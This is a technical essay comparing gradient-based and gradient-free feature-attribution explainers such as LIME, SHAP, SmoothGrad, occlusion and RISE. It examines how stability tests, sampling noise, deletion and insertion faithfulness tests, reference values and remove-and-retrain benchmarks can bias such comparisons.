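Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME, SHAP and occlusion with four explainers that work backwards through the network: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back layer by layer. They searched with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input to try. They allowed most explainers 200 calls per input, but LIME and SHAP only 40 because those two take longer to run.

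Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's comparison of the two families relies mainly on 100 MNIST digits. In their tabular tests, they treated the models as black boxes and compared only LIME and SHAP. On the digits, small changes to the image significantly affected every explainer, LIME most of all. They concluded that explainers that only query the model are more prone to instability.

The unequal budgets favoured LIME and SHAP. Another 160 calls could have raised their estimates but not lowered them, so the mismatch does not undermine the conclusion. The 200 calls given to the other explainers may not have been enough, since the search had to cover changes to all 784 pixels of a digit. Gradient-based explainers can be unstable. In one photograph of a bull mastiff, a barely visible change moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different plain-gradient heatmap.

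A bigger problem is that the Lipschitz estimate depends on the scale of an explainer's scores. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the ranking of the features unchanged but make the estimate ten times higher. LIME scores the removal of a whole superpixel, while the plain gradient scores a small change to one pixel. Copying the score of a 50-pixel superpixel to each of its pixels would also multiply its contribution to the distance by about seven, the square root of 50. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe no rescaling, so some of the gap may come from the size of the scores.

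Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, nevertheless cite the finding among their reasons for leaving LIME and SHAP out of their stability tests. They also left out the plain gradient and gradient times input as unstable.

### A network that explains itself

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), by the same two researchers, makes a comparison that is unequal in a different way. Its network produces an explanation along with each prediction. In the simplest form, the output is $f(x) = \theta(x) \cdot x$, where a neural network computes the coefficients $\theta(x)$, which serve as the attribution. Training penalises the difference between $\theta(x)$ and the gradient of $f$, which keeps the coefficients from changing quickly with $x$.

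They searched for the worst input to their own network by backpropagation. For the rival explainers, which they said were not differentiable end to end, they used Bayesian optimisation, with 40 calls for LIME and 200 for each of the others. LIME and SHAP are not differentiable end to end as people usually run them, but on a smooth network the plain gradient can be differentiated again. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the slope of its output before any final sigmoid or softmax is constant within each linear region. A search by backpropagation would not move there, just as PGD does not move where the model is flat.

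Backpropagation usually finds points where explanations are less stable than those found with a few black-box calls, so this mismatch probably worked against the paper's own network. That network was still the most stable by a wide margin, and the result holds unless backpropagation got stuck. But the network was trained for stability and the explainers it was compared with were not, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two families on an ordinary network.

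For images, the network can also learn its own higher-level features $h(x)$, and the estimate then divides by $\|h(x) - h(y)\|$ instead of $\|x - y\|$. If $h$ doubled every distance, the estimate would halve even though the explanations stayed the same. This problem doesn't arise on the tabular data, where $h(x) = x$ and the two distances are the same.

### Sampling noise looks like sensitivity

LIME draws new samples each time it runs. Vascotto and colleagues point out that the scores in two explanations of the same input can therefore differ in size and even in sign. SHAP has the same problem when it uses a sample of the on/off strings, and so does SmoothGrad because it adds random noise.

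Let $s$ be the typical distance between two attributions of the same input that use different random draws, and let $L$ be the rate at which the explainer's noise-free attribution changes. The measured ratio is then at most roughly

$$L + \frac{s}{\|x - y\|}$$

The noise doesn't shrink as $y$ approaches $x$, so the second term grows without limit. For example, an explainer with $L = 12$ and no noise scores 12 at any distance. A noisy explainer with $L = 1$ and $s = 0.01$ scores about 1.1 at a distance of 0.1, where it looks far more stable, but about 201 at a distance of 0.00005, where it looks far less stable.

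Neither 2018 paper describes reusing the same random draws each time an explainer runs. A search for the largest ratio could therefore have raised the estimates for LIME and SHAP just by moving close to the original input. In the self-explaining network paper, both explainers used 100 samples by default, fewer than the number of pixels in a digit image.

Sampling explains only part of the instability. In the original comparison, adding noise to a digit also dramatically changed the heatmap from occlusion, which involves no sampling. LIME's explanations can also jump for reasons that more samples wouldn't fix. A slight change to an image may move the boundaries of its superpixels. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that, with LIME's default bins for tabular data, two almost identical inputs can fall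 into different bins and get completely different explanations.

### The OpenXAI results divide by sampling

OpenXAI removes several of these inequalities. Its main stability score compares the relative change in the attribution with the relative change in the input:

$$\frac{\|x\|}{\|a(x)\|} \; \max_{y} \; \frac{\|a(x) - a(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}$$

Multiplying every score by ten no longer matters. OpenXAI also uses the same procedure for every explainer. It creates 1,000 neighbours by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, then selects 100 that keep the original prediction. The table gives the logarithm of the average score, where lower is better, for the synthetic data and for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants.

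| Explainer | Needs gradients? | Samples at random? | Logistic regression, synthetic | Logistic regression, COMPAS | Neural network, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | No | 1.17 | 1.49 | 3.59 |
| Plain gradient | Yes | No | 2.49 | 2.33 | 4.68 |
| Gradient times input | Yes | No | 2.50 | 2.41 | 4.99 |
| LIME | No | Yes | 9.10 | 10.64 | 15.23 |
| SHAP | No | Yes | 9.35 | 10.02 | 10.55 |
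| SmoothGrad | Yes | Yes | 9.69 | 11.39 | 17.33 |
| Random scores | No | Yes | 11.58 | 13.11 | 13.11 |

SmoothGrad uses gradients but scores worse than both LIME and SHAP in all three columns. The value for random scores indicates that these are natural logarithms, so the gap of 7.2 between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient on the synthetic data is a factor of about 1,300.

The logistic regression shows that this gap comes from sampling. The gradient of its probability is $w\,p(1-p)$. A small step $\delta$ changes the log-odds by at most $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, so it changes $p(1-p)$ by at most that fraction of its value. Averaging over nearby points preserves this limit, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad with unlimited samples both have a stability score of at most $\|w\|\,\|x\|$. Without sampling noise, SmoothGrad's actual score, about 16,000 before taking the logarithm, would require coefficients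 in the thousands, which is implausible when every feature runs from 0 to 1.

OpenXAI sets the random seed to 0 for all explainers, but SmoothGrad must still have added different noise vectors to $x$ and to its neighbours, perhaps because the software set the seed once instead of before every explanation. If the noise vectors had been the same, most of the error would have cancelled and SmoothGrad's score would have been close to the plain gradient's. With 20 features, a typical neighbour is about 0.000045 away, so dividing by the distance multiplies the noise by about 22,000.

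Relative stability scores can be inflated when an attribution is almost zero, because even a small absolute change is then a very large relative one. This may be why, for the neural network on the synthetic data, SmoothGrad scores 31.27 and LIME 21.11, far worse than the 11.58 for random attributions. SmoothGrad's attributions are almost zero where the network is nearly certain. Its published standard error is 1.00, which is the value OpenXAI would get if a single row accounted for almost the entire average, assuming it averages the scores before taking the logarithm, as its description suggests.

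OpenXAI's results show that sampling is enough to give a gradient-based explainer a poor score. OpenXAI includes no gradient-free explainer that works without sampling, so its results don't show whether one would score well.

### What happens without sampling noise

A proof by Khan and colleagues supplies part of the missing comparison. Suppose the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the input, even when some features are removed. With $d$ features, exact Shapley values and occlusion scores then change by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ per unit. The factor of 2 arises because each score is based on differences between two outputs, and the $\sqrt{d}$ comes from combining $d$ scores into one distance. The limit for RISE is $\sqrt{d}\,L$.

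The plain gradient has no such guarantee, because a function's slope can jump where its output doesn't. For example, when the input to $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ moves from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1), the output stays at 1. With reference values of zero, SHAP's scores go from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505), a change as large as the change in the input, so the ratio is 1. The gradient goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which gives a ratio of 100, even though both methods' attributions are correct at both points.

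A linear model has the opposite effect. For $f(x) = 5x_1 + x_2$, the gradient is (5, 1) everywhere, so its Lipschitz estimate is 0. SHAP's scores are $(5x_1, x_2)$, so its estimate is 5. SHAP looks less stable only because a feature's contribution is supposed to change when the feature does. So even with perfect search and no noise, a stability test can favour either family, depending on the shape of the model.

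The comparison is cleaner for SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which have the same expected attribution when they use the same Gaussian. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues used this to prove that both have the same stability limit. If the gradient's length never exceeds $G$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected attributions satisfy

$$\|a(x) - a(y)\| \le c \, \frac{G}{\sigma} \, \|x - y\|$$

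for a constant $c$. The reason is that the Gaussians around two nearby inputs overlap almost completely, so both explainers average over nearly the same points. More noise means more overlap and a lower limit. The published constant is ½, but a slightly rounded version of $f(x) = |x|$ shows that it has to be about 0.8. Its SmoothGrad score climbs from −1 to 1 as $x$ passes zero, with a slope of about $0.8/\sigma$ in the middle.

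The bound applies to the expected attributions, so it doesn't cover sampling noise. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues measured stability with finite samples by creating ten neighbours for each test row, taking the largest change in the attribution and averaging these changes over the rows. SmoothGrad's average levelled off with as few as 200 samples, while C-LIME's needed more samples and levelled off slightly higher. SmoothGrad's advantage here comes from lower sampling noise.

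### Separating the explainer from the network

An attribution can also change because the network treats two similar inputs differently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave open whether an explainer should hide this. Someone debugging a model would want to see every pixel that affects the model's output, including background noise, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon might want only the features that matter consistently.

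Kiourti and colleagues argue that a stability test should measure the explainer's weakness and not the network's. They count two inputs as similar only if they are close together and the network also gives them similar scores $F$ for the predicted class:

$$\|x - y\|_2 \le \rho \quad \text{and} \quad |F(x) - F(y)| \le \delta$$

Their measure is the average distance between the attributions of such inputs. They generate the inputs with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to make images that the other can't distinguish from real ones. They train a separate pair for each image, using about 1,500 copies of it. Random noise was a poor substitute because shifting each pixel by up to 0.05 made the classifier misclassify about half the images.

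They tested the measure on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays, using one well-trained and one badly trained network for each dataset. The digit networks had accuracies of 99 and 69 per cent. The new measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks. An older measure, based only on the distance between inputs, did not, ranking SmoothGrad second on the good digit network and first on the bad one.

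We would expect a constant order if the measure isolates the explainer, but differences in attribution size could also produce one. Kiourti and colleagues compare unscaled attributions, so an explainer that always returns larger numbers will tend to rank lower on every network. Similar outputs also don't guarantee that the network used the same features. The two inputs to $\max(x_1, x_2)$ above have identical outputs, but the measure would still give the gradient a worse score for correctly reflecting that a different feature determines the output in each case.

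The experiments didn't include LIME, SHAP or occlusion, so they don't settle the comparison between the families. They do give another reason not to treat stability as an end in itself, since SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer but scored lowest on a faithfulness test that removes features.

### A fairer protocol

A tester can avoid most of these problems by measuring sampling noise separately and treating all explainers alike:

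1. Explain each input several times with different random draws, and report how much the attributions vary. This is the instability a user would see on running the explainer twice. Report the number of model queries or backward passes as well, since more samples reduce the noise.
2. Measure sensitivity to the input with the same random draws at $x$ and $y$. SmoothGrad would reuse its noise vectors, and SHAP its on/off strings. Where the software doesn't allow this, average over enough seeds to make the noise much smaller than the change under study.
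3. Use the same black-box search and the same number of calls for every explainer, and set a minimum distance between $x$ and $y$. Plot the estimate against the number of calls. If it is still rising at the end, the budget was too small.
4. Divide each attribution by its length before comparing it with another. The distance between two scaled attributions can't exceed 2, so no single row can dominate the average. Report inputs with almost zero attributions separately, because their direction may be mostly rounding error.
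5. Compare slopes with slopes and contributions with contributions.

Vascotto and colleagues also call for bounded scores, in their case between 0 and 1, so that results are comparable across explainers, models and datasets.

A useful set of explainers for this comparison would include the plain gradient and SmoothGrad from the gradient-based family, and occlusion and SHAP from the gradient-free family, so that each family has one explainer that uses random sampling and one that doesn't. On a dataset with few features, the tester can also compute exact Shapley values. If the exact values are stable and SHAP's are not, SHAP needs more samples. If both are unstable, more samples won't help, and the tester should check whether the model itself changes sharply between the two inputs.

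## Do tests that remove features favour LIME and SHAP instead?

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP compute their scores by replacing features, as deletion and insertion tests do. We would therefore expect them to do better on these tests than an explainer that measures the effect of small changes, and for occlusion, part of this advantage is mathematically guaranteed.

### Why occlusion cannot lose the first step

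Suppose that occlusion and a deletion test both use zero as the reference value, and let $a_i$ be the occlusion score of feature $i$, which is its removal effect. The test starts by setting an explainer's top-ranked feature to zero. If that feature is $i$, the output becomes

$$f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) = f(x) - a_i$$

The original output $f(x)$ is the same for every explainer, so removing the feature with the largest $a_i$ lowers the output most. Occlusion ranks that feature first by definition, so no explainer can do better at this step.

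*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves two results of this kind for text. If a test checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision, occlusion gets the best possible score. If a test removes each word separately and correlates the drops in output with the attribution, occlusion gets a rank correlation of 1. The first result is exact only for two classes. With more classes, the removal that lowers the predicted class's probability most may not be the one that lets another class overtake it.

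*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) treats this as a reason to distrust such tests. A test that deletes a single word is itself an attribution method, called occlusion, so it measures how closely an explainer resembles occlusion.

### What happens after the first step

Occlusion's guarantee covers only the first feature removed. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with zero as the reference value, occlusion gives the scores (0, 0, 0.4), because removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone leaves the maximum at 1. SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). The table shows the output as a deletion test removes features in the order each method ranks them.

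| Ranking | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$ | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| SHAP: $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Occlusion wins the first step, but SHAP has the lower total and so the better deletion score.

SHAP has no guarantee at any particular step of a deletion or insertion test. In the Shapley formula, the sets of each size have a combined weight of $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of features. A feature's score therefore gives a weight of $1/M$ to the effect of removing it from the complete input, and the same weight to the effect of adding it to the empty input. The scores cover every stage of the test, but they average over all possible sets of features, while the test follows one order.

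On a linear model, removing a feature has the same effect whichever features have already been removed, so SHAP's order is the best possible at every step. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a reference value of zero give the same scores as SHAP, so they do equally well. The test therefore favours explainers that estimate the effect of removing features, including some that use gradients.

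LIME's scores are more relevant to the early steps of deletion than to those of insertion, because LIME gives the most weight to nearly complete inputs. However, LIME greys out whole superpixels, so a test that blacks out individual pixels differs from it in both the unit removed and the replacement value.

For RISE, suppose that each random mask keeps every pixel independently with probability $p$. The score of pixel $i$ is the average output over the masks that keep it:

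$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid i \text{ kept}] = \mathbb{E}[f] + (1 - p)\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid i \text{ kept}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid i \text{ removed}]\big)$$

Since $\mathbb{E}[f]$ and $p$ are the same for all pixels, RISE ranks pixels by their average removal effect in partly hidden images. If $p$ is one half, most of those images are about half hidden, so the ranking best suits the stage of the test when about half the pixels have been removed. The masks RISE uses in practice are smooth, so a pixel's score also reflects its neighbours.

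### Moving the test's reference value

If SHAP does well because it uses the same reference value as the test, its advantage should disappear when the test uses a different one. Hsieh and colleagues checked this by keeping the reference value for SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients at 0 (black) and changing the value that the test put in place of removed pixels from 0 to 1 (white). The table gives the deletion scores on MNIST, where lower is better.

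| Test's reference value | SHAP | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Expected Gradients | Plain gradient | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.36 | 119.91 | 134.64 | 138.57 | 214.81 | 453.01 |
| 0.25 | 115.88 | 204.75 | 133.06 | 161.28 | 162.24 | 426.21 |
| 0.5 | 271.11 | 424.66 | 258.50 | 195.47 | 209.83 | 392.69 |
| 0.75 | 481.67 | 712.46 | 305.38 | 250.57 | 305.17 | 451.18 |
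| 1 | 647.68 | 956.88 | 372.18 | 310.50 | 364.01 | 495.91 |

When the test replaces removed pixels with black, SHAP beats the plain gradient, with a score less than a third as high (lower is better). With mid-grey the plain gradient is ahead, and from a brightness of 0.75 upwards SHAP does worse than random scores. Integrated Gradients is well ahead of the plain gradient with black but slightly behind it with white, although both use derivatives. Expected Gradients, which averages over many reference inputs, changes less than SHAP or occlusion. On the insertion test, where higher is better, SHAP falls from 656.55 with black to 89.83 with white, while the plain gradient falls from 393.25 to 234.61.

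Occlusion isn't the best explainer even at zero. The test removes 5 per cent of the pixels at a time, about 39 per digit, so the guarantee for a single removal doesn't apply.

Hsieh and colleagues' theorem about features that already equal their reference value helps explain why SHAP can do worse than random. Replacing such a feature leaves the input unchanged, so ranking it highly takes a place that another feature could have filled.

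They also prove that any attribution that multiplies $x_i - x'_i$ by some other quantity, as Integrated Gradients does, gives a score of zero to a feature that equals its reference value. So does the Shapley value with a single reference input. With black as the reference value, SHAP and the deletion test therefore both ignore the black background of a digit. The plain gradient can rank background pixels highly, and each one worsens its result on the deletion test because replacing black with black leaves the image unchanged.

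If the test uses white as the reference value, replacing a digit's white strokes hardly changes the image, while replacing the black background changes it a great deal. SHAP still uses black, so it ranks the strokes first, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking that would score best on the test. This doesn't make SHAP's scores wrong, since they measure the effect of replacing pixels with black.

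The effect also appears in text. On Yahoo! Answers, when the test replaced words with zero vectors, SHAP's deletion score was 1.52 and the plain gradient's was 5.28. Using random word vectors instead changed the scores to 2.23 and 2.57, which removed most of SHAP's lead.

The ImageNet results are less clear. SHAP beats the plain gradient on deletion at all five reference values, but on insertion it does worse than random scores at every value except black. A mismatch of reference values can't explain both results. But SHAP's lead over random scores on deletion does shrink, from 42 per cent with black to 5 per cent with white. It is also unclear whether the explainers' zero meant black. Hsieh and colleagues normalised the photographs by subtracting the average colour, so if the explainers worked on normalised images, their zero was closer to mid-grey than to black.

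Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, also varied the reference value, using black, white and two kinds of random replacement. They scored nine explainers and three dummy maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. In a test that removed individual pixels, some pairs of reference values gave results with a rank correlation below 0.2, while in a test that removed square patches the correlation stayed above 0.85. They recommend running such tests with several reference values.

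Their study also gives evidence that such tests don't simply favour gradient-free explainers. They observe that gradient-based maps, which pick out sparse, scattered pixels, usually beat other maps on these two tests. The comparison included RISE but neither LIME nor SHAP. For one of the networks, a map of random values also ranked well on both tests. Scattered pixels may do well because blacking them out damages the whole image, whatever the model relied on. That could also be why SHAP, whose ImageNet maps are noisy, does well on deletion and badly on insertion.

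### How large is the gap on photographs?

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) asked why gradient-free explainers outperform gradient-based ones on image benchmarks. They measured faithfulness on 1,280 ImageNet photographs as the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The table gives their results for a ResNet50 network. "Filtered" means they applied a correction to the gradient. For the noise columns, they repeated the test with random noise instead of zero as the reference value.

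| Explainer | Needs gradients? | Zero | Zero, filtered | Noise | Noise, filtered | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 46.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 42.7 |
| SquareGrad | Yes | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 42.1 |
| Occlusion | No | 0.20 | – | 0.20 | – | 368 |
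| HSIC | No | 0.33 | – | 0.36 | – | 456 |
| Sobol | No | 0.34 | – | 0.33 | – | 578 |
| RISE | No | 0.41 | – | 0.34 | – | 626 |

SquareGrad is a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. HSIC and Sobol hide many regions at random, as RISE does, and estimate how strongly the output depends on each region.

With a reference value of zero, RISE has the best score but takes about 800 times as long as the plain gradient. However, the scores of gradient-based and gradient-free methods overlap. SquareGrad beats HSIC and Sobol without any correction, and occlusion barely beats the plain gradient. On a vision transformer, the gap between the best methods almost disappears, with 0.20 for HSIC, 0.19 for Integrated Gradients and 0.18 for RISE.

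Muzellec and colleagues attribute the low scores to noise in the gradient. They used a Fourier transform to split each heatmap into coarse and fine patterns, and found that gradient-based maps contain more of the fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next. Much of this noise comes from max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. When the gradient passes back through the network, it reaches only the position that held the largest value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. This pattern also appeared in an untrained network and weakened when they replaced max-pooling with averaging.

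Their correction, FORGrad, removes from the gradient all patterns finer than a cut-off. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and explainer, by trying a range of values on another 1,280 photographs and keeping the one with the highest faithfulness score. FORGrad raised the plain gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.28 and SmoothGrad's from 0.23 to 0.37, close to RISE's. But on a ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, it lowered Integrated Gradients' score from 0.11 to 0.07.

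### Worse explanations, or a poor match with the test?

Some of the gap seems to reflect worse explanations. Muzellec and colleagues checked how well the filtered gradient predicts the effect of small changes to a photograph, and its error was close to the original gradient's. So the fine patterns that filtering removed carried little information about the model, and a user who reads the heatmap as a ranking of pixels is better off without them. Filtering also made the plain gradient more stable, even though the researchers hadn't chosen the cut-off for that purpose.

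The remaining gap depends on the test's reference value. Filtered SmoothGrad is 0.04 behind RISE when that value is zero and 0.13 behind when it is noise. Muzellec and colleagues point out that filtering still raises scores when the reference value changes. It does so for every gradient-based explainer in the table, but it no longer brings most of them close to the gradient-free ones. Integrated Gradients loses three quarters of its score under the same change, with or without the filter.

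They suggest that gradient-free explainers may do well because their aims match the test, and give occlusion and deletion as their example. Occlusion is a poor example because it scores only 0.20. It hides one region at a time, so it matches the test only at the first removal, and many regions of a photograph can substitute for one another. RISE, HSIC and Sobol score much higher, and they hide many regions at once, as the test does for most of its steps.

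### Should a comparison leave gradient-free explainers out?

Some researchers consider the match between gradient-free explainers and removal tests such a serious problem that they exclude those explainers. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) propose a correction for gradients in transformers that treats certain parts of the network as constants during the backward pass, so that the contributions of the inputs and bias terms add up to the output. They tested it on eight types of network and compared it only with explainers that use the model's internals. On their main deletion score, where higher is better, the correction raised the gradient-based explainer FullGrad+ from an average of 40.6 to 64.2 across seven large models. Random attributions averaged 25.4.

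They leave out LIME, RISE and similar explainers partly because of the computation required, but mainly because these explainers "can be seen as directly optimizing the faithfulness metrics". They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A removal test is only a proxy for faithfulness, so an explainer built around removal could score well by exploiting the proxy's flaws.

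An explainer could improve its deletion score just by scattering its top pixels. As a control, Muzellec and colleagues scored random maps that contained no information about the model. Randomly scattered pixels got a deletion score of 0.138, where lower is better, almost as good as the plain gradient's 0.127, while a single random blob got 0.205. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score reduces the problem. On this combined score, where higher is better, the scattered maps got 0.041 and the plain gradient got 0.189.

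The opposite view is that an explainer is faithful because it measures the effect of removing features. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes gradient-free explainers as closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients, because they measure what the model does when evidence is kept or removed. If the test is valid, designing an explainer to do well on it is as legitimate as training a classifier to make fewer errors.

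The objection of Mehri and colleagues also doesn't separate gradient-free from gradient-based explainers as cleanly as their exclusion implies. LIME, SHAP and RISE don't use the score of a deletion test. They estimate average removal effects, which are related to that score but different from it. FORGrad, a correction for gradient-based explainers, does use the test score, because it picks the cut-off that maximises it. Integrated Gradients with a reference value of zero had the best insertion score on MNIST when the test also used zero, so a rule against explainers that match the test would have to exclude it too.

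Mehri and colleagues mainly claim that a correction improves gradients, and leaving out gradient-free explainers is reasonable when testing that claim. But users can't learn from these results whether RISE or SHAP would have explained the same models better.

### Explainers that search for the best test score

Zhou and Shah test the argument from Goodhart's law by building an explainer that explicitly optimises the score. A removal test uses only the model, the input and the ranking. An explainer that can query the model has all of these, so it can run the test itself on many rankings and return the one that scores best. A classifier can't do this with an accuracy test, because it doesn't have the correct labels.

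Their target combines two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the output as the top-ranked words are deleted, and sufficiency is the average remaining gap as those words are put back into an empty sentence. The target is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Trying every ranking of a 19-word sentence, the average length in their data, is impossible, so they use beam search:

1. Try each word in first place and compute its part of the score.
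2. Keep the 100 best partial rankings.
3. Extend each of them by every remaining word, and keep the best 100 again.
4. Repeat until every word has a place, then return the ranking with the highest score.

They ran the search on a RoBERTa language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They also trained models on altered reviews with random labels, in which an added sentence such as "I like this movie." revealed the label. The added words are the known correct answer for these models, and precision is the share of them that an explainer places at the top of its ranking. The last two columns give the precision with sentences added to both classes and with sentences added only to positive reviews.

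| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher) | Sufficiency (lower) | Difference (higher) | Precision, both classes | Precision, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
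| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Beam search beats LIME and SHAP on both removal measures, so neither explainer was strictly optimising the score. It was also slightly faster than LIME, taking 4.37 seconds with 100 partial rankings against LIME's 4.75. Keeping only the best partial ranking took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME, with a difference of 0.697. Occlusion is provably optimal when one word is removed, but it falls behind Integrated Gradients on the full test.

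The plain gradient's difference score is about a third of LIME's, but the two have almost the same precision when both classes have added sentences. This supports Zhou and Shah's explanation that the gradient's low removal scores partly reflect a poor match with the test.

They conclude that the worries about Goodhart's law are largely unfounded. Beam search did well on two of four other removal measures and was close to the leaders on a third. For example, it changed the decision by removing the fewest words, 25.2 per cent on average, against 28.1 for LIME and 54.5 for the plain gradient. They dismiss the remaining measure as flawed because random scores came first on it. When they shuffled the rankings with random noise, beam search's performance fell slightly faster than that of other explainers, but it stayed ahead.

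These checks mostly use the same operation as the target, deleting words, so they can't show whether that operation is a good proxy. The altered datasets provide a more independent check. Beam search clearly beat LIME on the removal test, but across six kinds of alteration its precision was higher than LIME's once, lower twice and the same three times. It was higher when only positive reviews had added sentences, so that deleting the sentence recreated the other class, which is the situation the target measures.

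Other researchers have used the same approach. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) searches directly for the words that give the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness, averaged over several explanation sizes. *DeepFaith* (2025) builds its explanation framework on a common formula for many published faithfulness measures. Combining measures makes it harder to exploit the weaknesses of any one of them, but it doesn't help with weaknesses they share, such as dependence on the choice of reference value.

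Zhou and Shah also make the reverse argument, that any explainer can be turned into a test that scores attributions by how close they are to the explainer's own. The explainer gets a perfect score on that test, so there is a removal test that SHAP wins and a gradient test that the plain gradient wins.

Whether optimising the test score is a fault therefore depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a lender asks which three entries in an application would lower the application's score most if they were reset to the average applicant's values. A removal test with those reference values measures this directly, so an explainer that searches for the three entries with the best test score is looking for what the lender asked for. The warning about Goodhart's law doesn't apply, because the test isn't a proxy for what the lender wants to know.

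It does apply when someone blacks out pixels to learn which parts of a photograph the model relied on. They don't want to know what the model does with photographs full of black dots, and an explainer can score well by finding dots that confuse the model. One proposed remedy is to retrain the model on altered images. A tester can also include the beam search explanation in the comparison. If that explanation scores clearly above LIME on the removal test but does no better on a separate check, as happened with five of the six kinds of altered review, then small differences on the removal test are weak evidence about which explanation is better.

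## Can a feature-removal test be made neutral?

An image classifier trained on ordinary photographs is not prepared for one with most of its pixels missing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because the altered photographs were off-distribution, meaning unlike its training data.

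A model's output can drop during a deletion test because the input has lost information, because it now looks strange, or both. This can favour explainers that query the model on altered inputs. When occlusion greys out a patch, its score combines the effect of losing the patch's content with the effect of adding an odd grey square. A test that greys out pixels measures the same combination, so the two agree partly because the model reacts to grey squares. The same applies to LIME and SHAP. The plain gradient uses no altered inputs, so its scores don't include this reaction.

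Off-distribution inputs can also benefit scattered heatmaps from either family, as the random-pixel control of Muzellec and colleagues suggested. These inputs therefore don't consistently favour gradient-based or gradient-free explainers, and correcting for them can shift the advantage towards either.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

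1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10 per cent of pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of the data with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set, five for each level of removal.
4. Measure their accuracy on the matching altered test set. Lower accuracy is better for the explainer, because it means the removed pixels held information that the new networks could not find elsewhere.

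On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad did worse than the single gradients it averages. But SquareGrad and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients instead of their average, did far better than random. All the explainers tested were gradient-based, so these results can't be used to judge LIME or SHAP.

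Computing time may help explain why gradient-free explainers are rare in ROAR comparisons. At the speeds Muzellec and colleagues measured, explaining ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about three hours with the plain gradient and about 93 days with RISE.

ROAR also changes the question. Hooker and colleagues illustrated the test with artificial data in which each input has 16 features:

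$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

Here $z$ determines the label, while $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features contain $z$. When Hooker and colleagues removed the other twelve first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until they began removing the four informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a good score to the worst possible ranking.

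But the original model did use the twelve uninformative features. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, and least squares gives these twelve weights that help cancel it. Setting those features to zero brings the noise back. An explainer that gave them some credit would have been right about what that model used, but wrong about which features carry information about the label, which is what ROAR measures.

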